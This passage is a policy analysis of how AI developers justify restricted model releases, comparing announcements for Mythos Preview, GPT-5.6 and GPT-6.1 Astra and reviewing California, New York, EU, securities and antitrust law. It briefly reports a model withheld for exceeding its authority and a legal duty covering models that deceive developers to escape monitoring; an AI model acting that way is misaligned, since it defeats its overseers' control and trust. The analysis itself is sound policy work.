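Developers did better on release, meeting 69 per cent of the eight indicators on average. Google met seven, Anthropic six and OpenAI five. Two of the eight raised these scores because they only require a company to publish its terms of use and a log of changes to the model, which all 13 developers did. Scores were lower on the indicators most relevant to restricted releases.

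| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| The stages of the model's release | 7 |
| Risk thresholds, including the level at which the company would not release a model | 7 |
| Whether anyone gets specialised access, with rough numbers by type of organisation | 2 (Amazon and IBM) |

The index covers the restriction well and includes a good deal of evidence. It also has an indicator for procedure, on whether an internal or external body reviews the model before deployment. No indicator covers the reasons for a release decision. The 2023 and 2024 editions covered how developers make release decisions, but the new edition covers the subject through stages and thresholds. Halden could score on both by publishing a timetable and a number without explaining either.

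Wan and colleagues ask for some of the facts that outsiders would need to check a commercial reason for restricting a release. One of their indicators is whether a developer discloses the computing power and time a model needs to complete a specified task on specified hardware. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed this in 2025. If Anthropic had published these figures for Mythos Preview and its older models, outsiders could have estimated how much serving capacity a general release would have used.

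One of their scoring rules would also be useful in a norm about reasons. A developer can earn the point for information it doesn't have if it says so and names the organisation it depends on for it. If a contract forbids disclosure, the developer generally gets the point for being clear about the contract. Under a similar rule, a company that restricted a model for a government could get credit for stating that officials had not explained their concern.

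The index does not cover decisions to withhold a model. It scores each company on a flagship model the company has released, so OpenAI's explanation of its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra would not affect its score.

### What developers have promised

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to be publicly transparent about how they carried this out. A company may still withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it is commercially sensitive and the harm from revealing it would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. In those cases, it should share more detail with trusted parties such as its home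 government.

The commercial exception covers Halden's server forecasts, which are sensitive commercial information, but it may not cover a statement that Halden is short of servers, particularly if customers have already noticed slow service. The companies did not promise to disclose commercial reasons, but the exception does not stop them from mentioning one briefly.

OpenAI went further in the April 2025 version of its safety framework. For major deployments, it promised to publish the scope of its tests, their results and its reasons for deploying, with redactions where necessary. It also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but promised to acknowledge this publicly. This is the closest any of these documents comes to promising to disclose a competitive reason, but it applies only if competition leads OpenAI to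 relax its safeguards, not to restrict a model. The promise to publish its reasons covers deployments, so it did not clearly oblige OpenAI to explain why it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

Google DeepMind promised less to the public in the September 2025 version of its framework. The company aims to inform the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses a serious, unmitigated risk. Google has separately described its usual release stages, in a passage that Wan and colleagues quote. It may test a model internally, then offer it to trusted testers, then to a small share of users, and may also phase releases by country and language. Readers can learn the general procedure from this description, but not why a particular model is still at a particular stage.

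Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models as well as system cards. In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that its own staff used the model heavily for programming, generating data and other tasks. This disclosure helps explain the restriction, since readers might otherwise assume that nobody outside Project Glasswing was using the model. Anthropic also wrote that it would ask the report's internal and external reviewers whether its redactions were appropriate, which is a good safeguard against a company hiding embarrassing facts by calling them dangerous. But the report covers the level of risk, not why Anthropic chose a particular kind of release.

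Anthropic's safety framework did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview, so the public could not find the reasons for the decision there. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think* interpreted Anthropic's statement about this as meaning that the framework had failed to control the release. A commenter disagreed, and thought Anthropic simply meant that the danger was specific, rather than a general danger from an overly powerful model.

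Voluntary promises are also easy to neglect. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would protect their models' weights. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were doing so. A year later, 8 of the 13 companies in the index had disclosed their security measures, some of them because the researchers had asked. Developers may therefore disclose more when asked a specific question by someone who will publish the answer than when they have only made a general promise of transparency.

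### Proposals since the Mythos and Astra decisions

Commentators on the 2026 restrictions mainly argued about who should make such decisions, and several wanted regulators or independent bodies to take part. But an outside body can be as secretive as a company, as the US government was about its own review framework.

The questions that four members of Congress sent to Howard Lutnick about Fable 5 came closer to a disclosure norm. A customer could ask a developer some of the same questions, such as what would end the restriction and who would decide.

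Customers could also ask Anthropic to follow the kind of clear, fact-based process that it demanded from the government over the same order. However, a government that forces a company to withdraw a product owes it more of an explanation than a company owes prospective customers.

### The three announcements compared

The table restates the proposals as seven items and applies them to three public explanations: Anthropic's launch post and system card for Mythos Preview, OpenAI's 26 June post on GPT-5.6, and press-reported comments on GPT-6.1 Astra by OpenAI's head of safety systems. "Met" means the developer gave a specific answer. "Partly" means it addressed the item but left out something an outsider would need.

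| What the developer should state | Who asks for it | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction: who may use the model, and for what | Wan and colleagues | Met: 11 named partners and over 40 others, for cybersecurity only | Partly: about 20 companies, unnamed | Partly: not released, but unclear whether delayed or cancelled |
| Reasons: the danger or request behind the restriction | Kembery and Reed | Met: skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Partly: a government request, without the government's reason | Met: worse alignment and exceeding its authority |
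| Reasons: whether commercial considerations mattered | Nobody | Missing | Partly: cited capacity, but only for a faster version | Missing |
| Evidence: the test results | Partnership on AI | Met: a full system card | Partly: OpenAI's risk level, but not the government's evidence | Partly: worse than GPT-6 Astra, with no scores |
| Evidence: the threshold | Wan and colleagues | Missing | Partly: below "Critical", but no threshold for this restriction | Missing: an undefined "bar" |
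| Procedure: who decided, and how | Liang and colleagues | Partly: describes the release process, but not the standard applied | Partly: mentions the government, but is vague about its role | Missing |
| Procedure: what would change the decision | Kembery and Reed | Partly: better safeguards, with no date or standard | Partly: "in the coming weeks", with no condition | Missing |

Anthropic explained its decision best, meeting three of the seven items. OpenAI met one for GPT-6.1 Astra and none for GPT-5.6. The difference is largely due to Anthropic's system card. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the card was 244 pages long and the first that Anthropic had published for a model it was not offering commercially. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it, because no proposal described here clearly required a system card for this kind of restriction.

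Some of the evidence in the card is less informative than its length suggests. *Overview*, a summary of the card, reports that Mythos Preview solved every task in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. A perfect score can't show how far the model's abilities exceed the test, or where a sensible threshold would lie.

OpenAI's explanation of GPT-5.6 gets "partly" on every item, as one would expect when the decision was not entirely the company's own. But OpenAI could have filled some of the gaps, for example by mentioning the customer-by-customer approval that Sam Altman had described to staff.

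The comparison puts GPT-6.1 Astra at a disadvantage because a system card can cover more than a few remarks to a newspaper, but OpenAI chose that format. The company was more direct about its product's faults than many would be. Still, a one-page statement with the test scores, the required score, the date of the decision and the conditions for releasing a successor would have supplied most of the missing information.

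The table counts answers but doesn't test whether they are true. A dishonest developer could satisfy all seven items with false answers, and a long document can make an important fact hard to find, as Anthropic's card for Fable 5 did with the hidden limit. The Partnership on AI recognised a similar problem in 2021, when it listed a false sense of security among the risks of its own recommendations.

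Missing answers can also differ in seriousness. Anthropic probably left out a reason that mattered, given what it wrote about cost in the leaked draft. No comparable document suggests that OpenAI had a commercial reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's answer counts as missing only because the company did not address the possibility, which it could have done in a sentence.

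## What the law requires developers to say

A law can require a developer to explain a restriction, or it can only forbid the developer to mislead people if it chooses to speak. Suppose Halden, the invented company that offers its model to thirty banks, restricted the model only because it was short of servers. Halden would break the law by staying silent if it had a duty to explain. If its only duty was not to mislead, it could stay silent, but it could not claim that it restricted the model because criminals might misuse it. AI laws in California, New York and the European Union contain both kinds of duty. The duties to explain mostly concern how dangerous a model is, not why its developer restricted it.

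### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it "deploys" a model. A developer deploys a model when it lets anyone outside the company use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software. Giving access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count as deployment. The report must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which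 outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

Halden could comply by stating that customers may test only their own systems. It would not have to give a reason for the restriction. It might not have to mention that it had only thirty customers, because the law requires developers to disclose restrictions on uses, not on users.

The law does require reasons in two other cases. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers may also redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. If Halden redacted a server forecast as a trade secret, readers would at least learn that commercial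 information had been withheld. But Halden would have no redaction to justify if it had left the forecast out of the report.

Large developers also have to follow their own frameworks, and the state can penalise them if they don't. If a developer promised in its framework to explain restricted releases, the state could therefore probably enforce that promise, at least where catastrophic risk was involved.

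The duty not to mislead is broader. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. This ban applies to interviews and blog posts as well as required documents, and to models that the developer never released. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, which should protect a developer that carefully assessed a danger and still overestimated it.

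But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The model has to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It also has to do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The ban might therefore not apply to Halden even if it lied about fearing bank robbers, because people would be directing the thefts and the losses might be less than $1 billion.

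Halden might instead say, truthfully, that it restricted the model to prevent a catastrophic attack, and leave out the server shortage. The text of the law does not settle whether that omission would mislead people about how Halden manages the danger or only about how it runs its business, so a court would have to decide.

Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic was earning that much about every half hour in early 2026. The penalty also applies only to large developers, although the ban covers smaller ones too. Whistleblowers may be a stronger deterrent. If an employee who assesses serious risks reports a suspected violation to the attorney general, the developer may not retaliate. These employees are among the most likely to know if a stated danger had little to do with a decision.

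A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that the ban would lead companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, since silence is safer than a statement a court might call misleading. The good-faith exemption and the low penalty make this less likely. A large developer also can't stay entirely silent, because it has to summarise its risk assessments whenever it deploys a model. But the worry is reasonable for voluntary statements, which include nearly everything developers have said about why they restrict models.

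### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows SB 53 closely, with the same thresholds, definition of "deploy", contents for the transparency report, and rules on redactions and misleading statements. The act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

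The penalties are higher, at up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. The attorney general brings cases, and the act gives private citizens no right to sue.

The most important difference for release explanations is that a state office will administer the act and can write rules for it. The office may consider additional publication requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". It could perhaps use this power to ask developers why they restricted a model, without a new law. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power.

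### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the duties apply to companies that place such models on the EU market. The Commission has been able to fine these companies since 2 August 2026. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary Code of Practice, and GGI lists Anthropic among the signatories.

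The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission) commits signatories to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, and otherwise to restrict it, withhold it or take it off the market as necessary. Its examples of suitable safety measures include limiting access to vetted users and widening access gradually.

Signatories also have to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time they place a model on the market, though the office can allow a short delay. The report contains:

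- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail;
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, including whether outsiders, such as a government, influenced the decision.

This comes closer than either American law to a duty to explain a release decision. If OpenAI had offered GPT-5.6 in Europe during its limited preview, the third item would have covered the White House's part in the decision. But the Code requires developers to explain why a release is safe, and not why they limited it. Halden would have to show that giving the model to thirty banks posed an acceptable risk. It could leave out the server shortage, because it would not have to show that giving the model to three hundred banks would be too risky.

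The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. Signatories publish a summary only if it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from it. Unlike California's law, the Code does not require them to justify each removal publicly. They must record key risk management decisions and show those records to the AI Office on request, which could help an official judge whether a stated danger influenced a decision.

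Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with yearly sales of $19 billion could face a fine of about $570 million. The grounds include giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information that it has requested. This ground does not cover a false reason given to the public in a launch post.

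### Partner-only, internal and abandoned models

The table shows how these rules apply to three kinds of restricted model, assuming that each model exceeds the computing thresholds, its developer is large and has signed the EU Code, and New York's act is in force.

| Rule | Offered only to partners | Used only inside the company | Abandoned before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York: public transparency report | Yes, unless partners mainly develop or evaluate the model | No | No |
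| California and New York: confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Only for the developer's own use | Yes | Only for use before the developer abandoned it |
| California and New York: ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU: Model Report to the AI Office | Yes, if the developer offers the model on the EU market | Only for some uses | No |

Project Glasswing's partners used Claude Mythos Preview to secure their own software, so Anthropic appears to have deployed the model as California law defines the term. If so, it had to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, though the law did not require a 244-page system card. A developer could try to avoid reporting by describing its partners as evaluators, but this would be hard to defend if they were paying to use the model in their ordinary work.

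Under the EU's AI Act, a model can be on the market without being released to the public. According to the law firm Freshfields, a model is on the market once a company first makes it available in the EU in the course of commercial activity, paid or free, for example through an API. But Mythos went mainly to American companies, and The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that the European Commission had spent weeks seeking access without success. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, describes it as unclear whether the act would cover a model that was blocked in the EU but used to hack systems there.

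According to GMT8 Press, a Commission spokesman read the Code more broadly, saying that signatories have to assess and reduce a service's risks "whether or not it is offered in Europe". Both views may be right, since a company can promise more than the law requires. But the Model Report is due only when a model reaches the European market, so a developer can postpone it by leaving European companies off its list of partners. Anthropic later offered the EU access to Mythos, as the Financial Times' *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* reported.

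Developers can keep internal models almost entirely out of public view. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but exempts these reports from its public records law. State officials may therefore know something about the unreleased models that worried employees at Anthropic and OpenAI, while the public had to rely on a leak to Axios. The EU treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A company that used a withheld model to screen its customers' requests would probably meet this test, but a company that used it only for research might not.

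Abandoned models get the least scrutiny under these rules, none of which required OpenAI to tell the public why it had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. SB 53 does require a confidential report within 15 days if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. That covers the worst kind of deception, but not every case in which a model misleads its developer about its work. The EU's Model Report includes a company's reasons for proceeding with a model, so a company that decides not to proceed has no such reasons to report.

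### Consumer-protection and securities law

Older laws against deception also apply to AI developers. SB 53 expressly leaves their other legal duties in place. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices. It treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their decisions about a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. It generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Many states have similar laws that also let customers sue.

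The hard part would be showing that a false reason for a restricted release affected a purchase. People on the waiting list for Halden's new model haven't bought it, so a lie can't have led them to buy it. But Halden may also sell an older model on the same overloaded servers, and a customer misled into buying that one would have a better complaint. If Halden blamed criminals for the restriction to hide the shortage of capacity, a bank might sign a year's contract for the older model without realising that the service was likely to be slow.

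Anthropic's hidden limit on Claude Fable 5 was closer to an ordinary consumer protection case than most false reasons for restricting a release would be, because it affected a product people were already paying for. Anthropic could have replied that it had disclosed the limit in the system card, but the FTC and the courts have long held that fine print does not necessarily correct a misleading overall impression.

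Investors have separate protection under securities law. Rule 10b-5, the main American anti-fraud rule, forbids false statements of material fact in connection with the sale of securities. It also forbids half-truths, which are statements that mislead because they leave out a fact. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that the rule does not punish pure silence. An investor also has to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

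A false reason could mislead investors about when sales will begin. If Halden says it is waiting for thirty banks to repair their systems, investors may expect it to sell the model widely as soon as the banks finish. If the real obstacle is a lack of servers, those sales may come much later and cost Halden much more. Giving a true safety reason while hiding an equally serious server shortage could be a half-truth, because it could mislead investors in the same way.

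The rules are stricter for a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Once the statement takes effect, investors can sue the company over a material falsehood or misleading omission without proving it meant to deceive them. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to mention every serious risk to the business, including ones they left out of their launch posts.

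### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, nearly five months after its confidential filing. On the cover, the company warns that the prospectus is incomplete and may change.

Consistent with its public warnings, Anthropic told investors in its S-1 filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The filing has 90 pages on risk, according to ABC News (2026) in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*.

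The emphasis seems to have differed, though. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely and found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated controlling AI as a mostly routine problem. He thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A month later, Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that the company might hold back at its own expense. The two messages don't contradict each other, but an investor reading the filing and someone reading Axios could form different ideas of how much revenue Anthropic would give up.

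The filing is also relevant to the safety reason Anthropic gave in June for limiting Fable 5's help with frontier AI research. By Mowshowitz's account, the company told investors in October that using AI to improve AI was central to its business plan, and that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. Anthropic therefore had a large commercial interest in the same work it had made harder for others. This doesn't prove that Anthropic imposed the limit for commercial reasons, but its June explanation would have been more complete if it had acknowledged that interest.

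Mowshowitz put Anthropic's spending commitments for computing capacity at roughly $800 billion and expected it to need more. Customers had heard about capacity mainly as a reason for rationing Fable 5, not for restricting Mythos Preview. The size of the commitments makes it more plausible that Anthropic considered capacity in major release decisions, but it is weak evidence of what the company considered in April, because a company can sign such contracts to prepare for future growth.

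According to the cover, Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors are legally required to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. Having both financial and safety motives for a release decision would therefore be evidence that the directors were doing their job.

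### The antitrust suit over a slowdown

A developer can be sued even if its stated safety reasons are true, if it appears to have agreed on them with its competitors. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development so that safety measures could keep up. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said publicly the same day that they agreed with him. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in northern California.

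The plaintiffs argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American antitrust law generally protects such requests, so an objection to them would have had little chance of succeeding.

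The main question will probably be whether the companies agreed at all. Competitors may reach the same decision separately, even if each knows what the others are doing. The companies can argue that their leaders only endorsed an idea in public. The plaintiffs can point to the timing and to what Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes as a public agreement to "pace the frontier".

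The companies' leaders disagreed about the legal risk. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption to begin work. The plaintiffs may quote Amodei to show that he saw this risk, though a cautious executive would also ask for a waiver before making any agreement.

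If the court does find an agreement, a sincere concern for safety may not excuse it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. AI companies could try to distinguish their case by showing that they restricted only a specific dangerous activity, but they could not simply argue that competition itself was too dangerous.

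Press coverage has so far dealt with the complaint filed in September, whose allegations remain unproven. The suit concerns the pace of development across the industry, not the release of a particular model, and it poses little risk to a company that decides independently to restrict its own model. But even an unsuccessful suit is expensive, and lawyers can search a company's public statements and internal emails for signs of coordination.

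Companies may therefore become warier of giving reasons that mention their rivals. Suppose Halden has decided on its own to hold back its model until other developers have equally good safeguards, because releasing it sooner would start a race. That would be a useful exit condition, but Halden's lawyers might worry that stating it would look like an offer to rivals to wait if they did too. They might advise Halden to mention only its own test results. That statement could be true and legally safer, but outsiders would not know what Halden was waiting for.

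A commercial reason carries less of this risk. If Halden can show that it was short of servers, it had a reason to restrict the model whatever its competitors did, which makes a secret agreement less likely. Anthropic's position is more awkward because, by Mowshowitz's reading, it told investors that it would accept outside evaluators on its own but would not otherwise slow the frontier unless the rest of the industry did too. On that reading, any further slowdown depends on the kind of joint action that the plaintiffs say is illegal unless the government requires or permits it.

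## The argument for disclosing commercial reasons, and its objections

No law or published norm clearly requires developers to tell the public about the commercial reasons for a restricted release. The argument that they should do so anyway has four premises:

1. Restricted releases affect people who have no say in them.
2. Those people can judge a decision only if they know its main reasons.
3. Commercial reasons affect how much weight a safety claim deserves.
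4. Disclosing commercial reasons costs less than it gains.

Therefore, developers should disclose the commercial reasons for their restrictions.

Different people have made parts of this argument, but most were arguing for something else, such as open models or better safety tests. The argument also assumes that people affected by a decision should be able to judge it. A developer that rejects this assumption could accept the first three premises and still see no reason to explain itself.

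### People with no say

When Halden, the invented company, gives thirty banks its model for finding security flaws, customers of every other bank have to wait for the same protection. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, warns more broadly that if companies keep their best models behind paywalls because of uncertain risks, everyone else will depend on a few firms for technology they can't inspect or adapt.

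Some countries would have few alternatives. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips used for AI. Elsewhere, a model that people can download and run on ordinary servers may be the most practical option. Gomes argues that if developers restrict such models without offering a supervised alternative, users will turn to informal channels and less regulated providers. The restriction could then move the danger to those channels and providers instead of reducing it.

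A developer could object that all business decisions affect outsiders. A bakery that closes on Mondays inconveniences its neighbours, but it doesn't owe them an explanation. That is a fair reply to the view that companies must justify every refusal to sell. But if the bakery said it closed on Mondays to protect the neighbours, they could reasonably ask what the danger was and whether Mondays were also unprofitable. Similarly, a developer that cites public safety invites the public to examine its decision.

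General releases also affect people who have no say in them. If Halden sold its model to everyone and criminals used it to rob a bank, the bank's customers would suffer. The first premise therefore supports asking for the reasons behind general releases as well as restricted ones.

### Evidence and motive

Many critics of developers want evidence and show little interest in motives. The EFF, for example, criticised the GPT-2 announcement for its lack of evidence but did not ask for OpenAI's private reasons. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* calls on companies to publish enough test results and forecasts for outside experts to evaluate their safety claims. On this view, the directors' motives have no bearing on whether Halden's model can break into 14 of 20 payment systems, and good intentions would not make up for a badly designed test.

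This objection defeats the second premise as worded, because an expert with good evidence can judge the danger without knowing anyone's motive. But developers choose which evidence to publish. Wan and colleagues found that only 4 of 13 companies evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. They also found that only IBM published a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce, and noted that companies have a reason to publish results that make their models look more capable than competitors'. If readers know what Halden gains from appearing to have a powerful model, they have more reason to ask about tests it left out.

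Evidence of danger also leaves much of a restriction unexplained. The test result doesn't show why Halden chose thirty banks instead of two hundred. A small bank planning next year's budget needs to know whether it is waiting for other banks to finish their repairs or for Halden to install more servers. Kembery and Reed argue that governments and businesses that rely on AI models need clear guidance on the access they can expect. The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. People can judge the danger from evidence, but they need to know the main reasons for the restriction to judge its terms and predict when it will end.

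### How much weight a safety claim deserves

A calculation with invented figures shows how a commercial reason can weaken a safety claim. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Halden's model is dangerous. If the model is dangerous, Halden will announce this 90 per cent of the time. If it is harmless, Halden will raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time, or 60 per cent if it wants an excuse for a server shortage. Because the reader starts with even odds, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, reduces to

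chance of danger after the announcement = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + rate of false alarms)

The second row of the table adds a positive result from an independent test that flags 80 per cent of dangerous models and 5 per cent of harmless ones.

| What the reader has | Halden has no commercial reason | Halden has a commercial reason |
|---|---|---|
| The announcement alone | 90% | 60% |
| The announcement and the test | 99% | 96% |

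If Halden discloses its commercial reasons, the reader knows which column to use. This makes a large difference when the reader has only the company's word, and very little once an independent tester has confirmed the danger. Disclosing commercial reasons therefore matters most for announcements with little published evidence, such as OpenAI's about GPT-6.1 Astra. Even in the worst case in the table, the announcement raises the reader's estimate of how likely the danger is.

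A company could object that it has no single motive to disclose. Suppose Halden has five directors, and three voted for the restriction because they feared criminals, one because servers were short and one to please a large customer. Any statement of "Halden's motive" would simplify this. But the same objection would apply if Halden announced that it restricted the model because of criminals. Anthropic wrote that it withheld Mythos Preview "largely" because of the model's capabilities. A company that can rank its safety reason can also list the other reasons its leaders discussed.

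Another objection is that a restriction may be right even if it is profitable. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, wrote that withholding Mythos was unusual for a company reportedly preparing to sell shares, but could benefit the company in the long run. The Axios journalist Bradley Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, quoted the technology investor Gavin Baker, who thought Dario Amodei was surely sincere when he proposed new AI regulation in September, although the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term".

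Both observations are compatible with the third premise, which concerns how far to rely on a company's word, not whether its decision is right. Audiences may still confuse these two questions and treat an admitted benefit as proof of a pretext. Experiments on energy companies suggest that admitting self-interest usually does little harm, but they don't rule this out for AI developers.

A further problem with asking companies to disclose their motives is that leaders who sincerely believe their safety explanation will only repeat it. Ben Thompson, who thinks Anthropic sincerely believes its safety arguments, gives an example in Stratechery. Anthropic decided to keep data from all use of Fable 5 for 30 days, including data from business customers to whom it had promised to retain none. It gave safety as the reason and said it would not train on the data. Thompson expected it to train on it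 eventually because the data was so valuable. Asking what data the company will hold, and what prevents it from using that data commercially, would be more informative than asking about its motives.

Commercial facts can also make a safety claim more believable. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about whether companies would publicly release models that could automate AI research. In ten of the transcripts, researchers cited financial pressure as a reason to release them, and the study also records the view that withholding a model is expensive. A developer that could show it had lost a lot of money by restricting a model would have good evidence that its safety concerns were sincere. But researchers also described companies selling weaker versions while keeping the strongest for themselves, which would reduce the loss.

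### What disclosure would cost

The fourth premise compares total costs with total gains. The developer would bear most of the costs, while the public would get most of the gains, so a developer might refuse to disclose its reasons even if the premise is true.

The most obvious objection is that disclosure could reveal trade secrets. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, explains that American law can protect almost any information that is commercially valuable because a company keeps it secret. This can include computing resources, business strategy and even the fact that a developer is pursuing a particular ability. Halden could therefore try to claim nearly all its commercial reasons as trade secrets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information private, such as details of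 their training data, but adds that secrecy can also hide problematic practices.

A developer loses little by disclosing a commercial reason that its rivals already know. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes this point about disclosure in general. In April 2026, OpenAI was already giving investors an estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity, so Anthropic would have told its main rival little by admitting that capacity had affected the Mythos decision. Rivals may not know about an unannounced contract, but a developer could disclose that a contract limits access without publishing its full terms.

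Some disclosures could make competition more dangerous. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that if developers report how much computing power they give to internal models, a sudden increase at one company could cause others to race. Halden can avoid this by stating how many customers it can serve, without revealing how it divides its chips between customers and research.

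The risk of helping attackers is a serious reason to withhold test results, but rarely a reason to withhold commercial information. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general insights widely and giving detailed scenarios only to trusted technical bodies. Disclosing a server shortage wouldn't help anyone break into a bank. However, if Halden limited access because it could afford only enough staff to monitor thirty customers, disclosing this would show attackers how weak its monitoring was.

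Lawyers will worry more about lawsuits. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). A customer could also quote Halden's admission of a shortage in a complaint about slow service. But leaving out the commercial reason has legal risks too, because a half-truth can mislead investors.

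The workshop participants suggested safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences of reporting risks. A similar protection for disclosing commercial reasons would need limits so that it didn't also protect companies that lied. It might cover only accurate statements that a company made when it announced the restriction.

A legal duty to disclose would raise objections that a voluntary norm would not. a16z's *AI Model Facts* argues that the US Constitution lets the government compel commercial disclosures only in limited circumstances, and that such duties burden small companies most. As a technology investor, a16z has a stake in the outcome. Small companies do have fewer people to write reports, but a law could exempt them. Hattingh thinks lawmakers can meet the constitutional concern by requiring only factual disclosures reasonably related to safety. A statement about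 server capacity is factual, though its connection to safety is debatable. A requirement to state the directors' motives would be harder to defend on either ground.

Hattingh also warns lawmakers against promising too much secrecy now. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not publish pesticide data that it had promised to keep secret when Monsanto supplied it. The company had no such protection for data it supplied once the law no longer guaranteed secrecy. If today's AI laws lead developers to expect secrecy, they may be able to challenge later disclosure rules as an unconstitutional taking of their property.

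A developer that agrees to disclose its commercial reasons may still use stock phrases. Halden could write that "safety and commercial considerations both informed our decision", which would technically comply but tell readers almost nothing. Mowshowitz described filings like Anthropic's as "mostly repetitious boilerplate", although he thought some parts were still worth reading closely.

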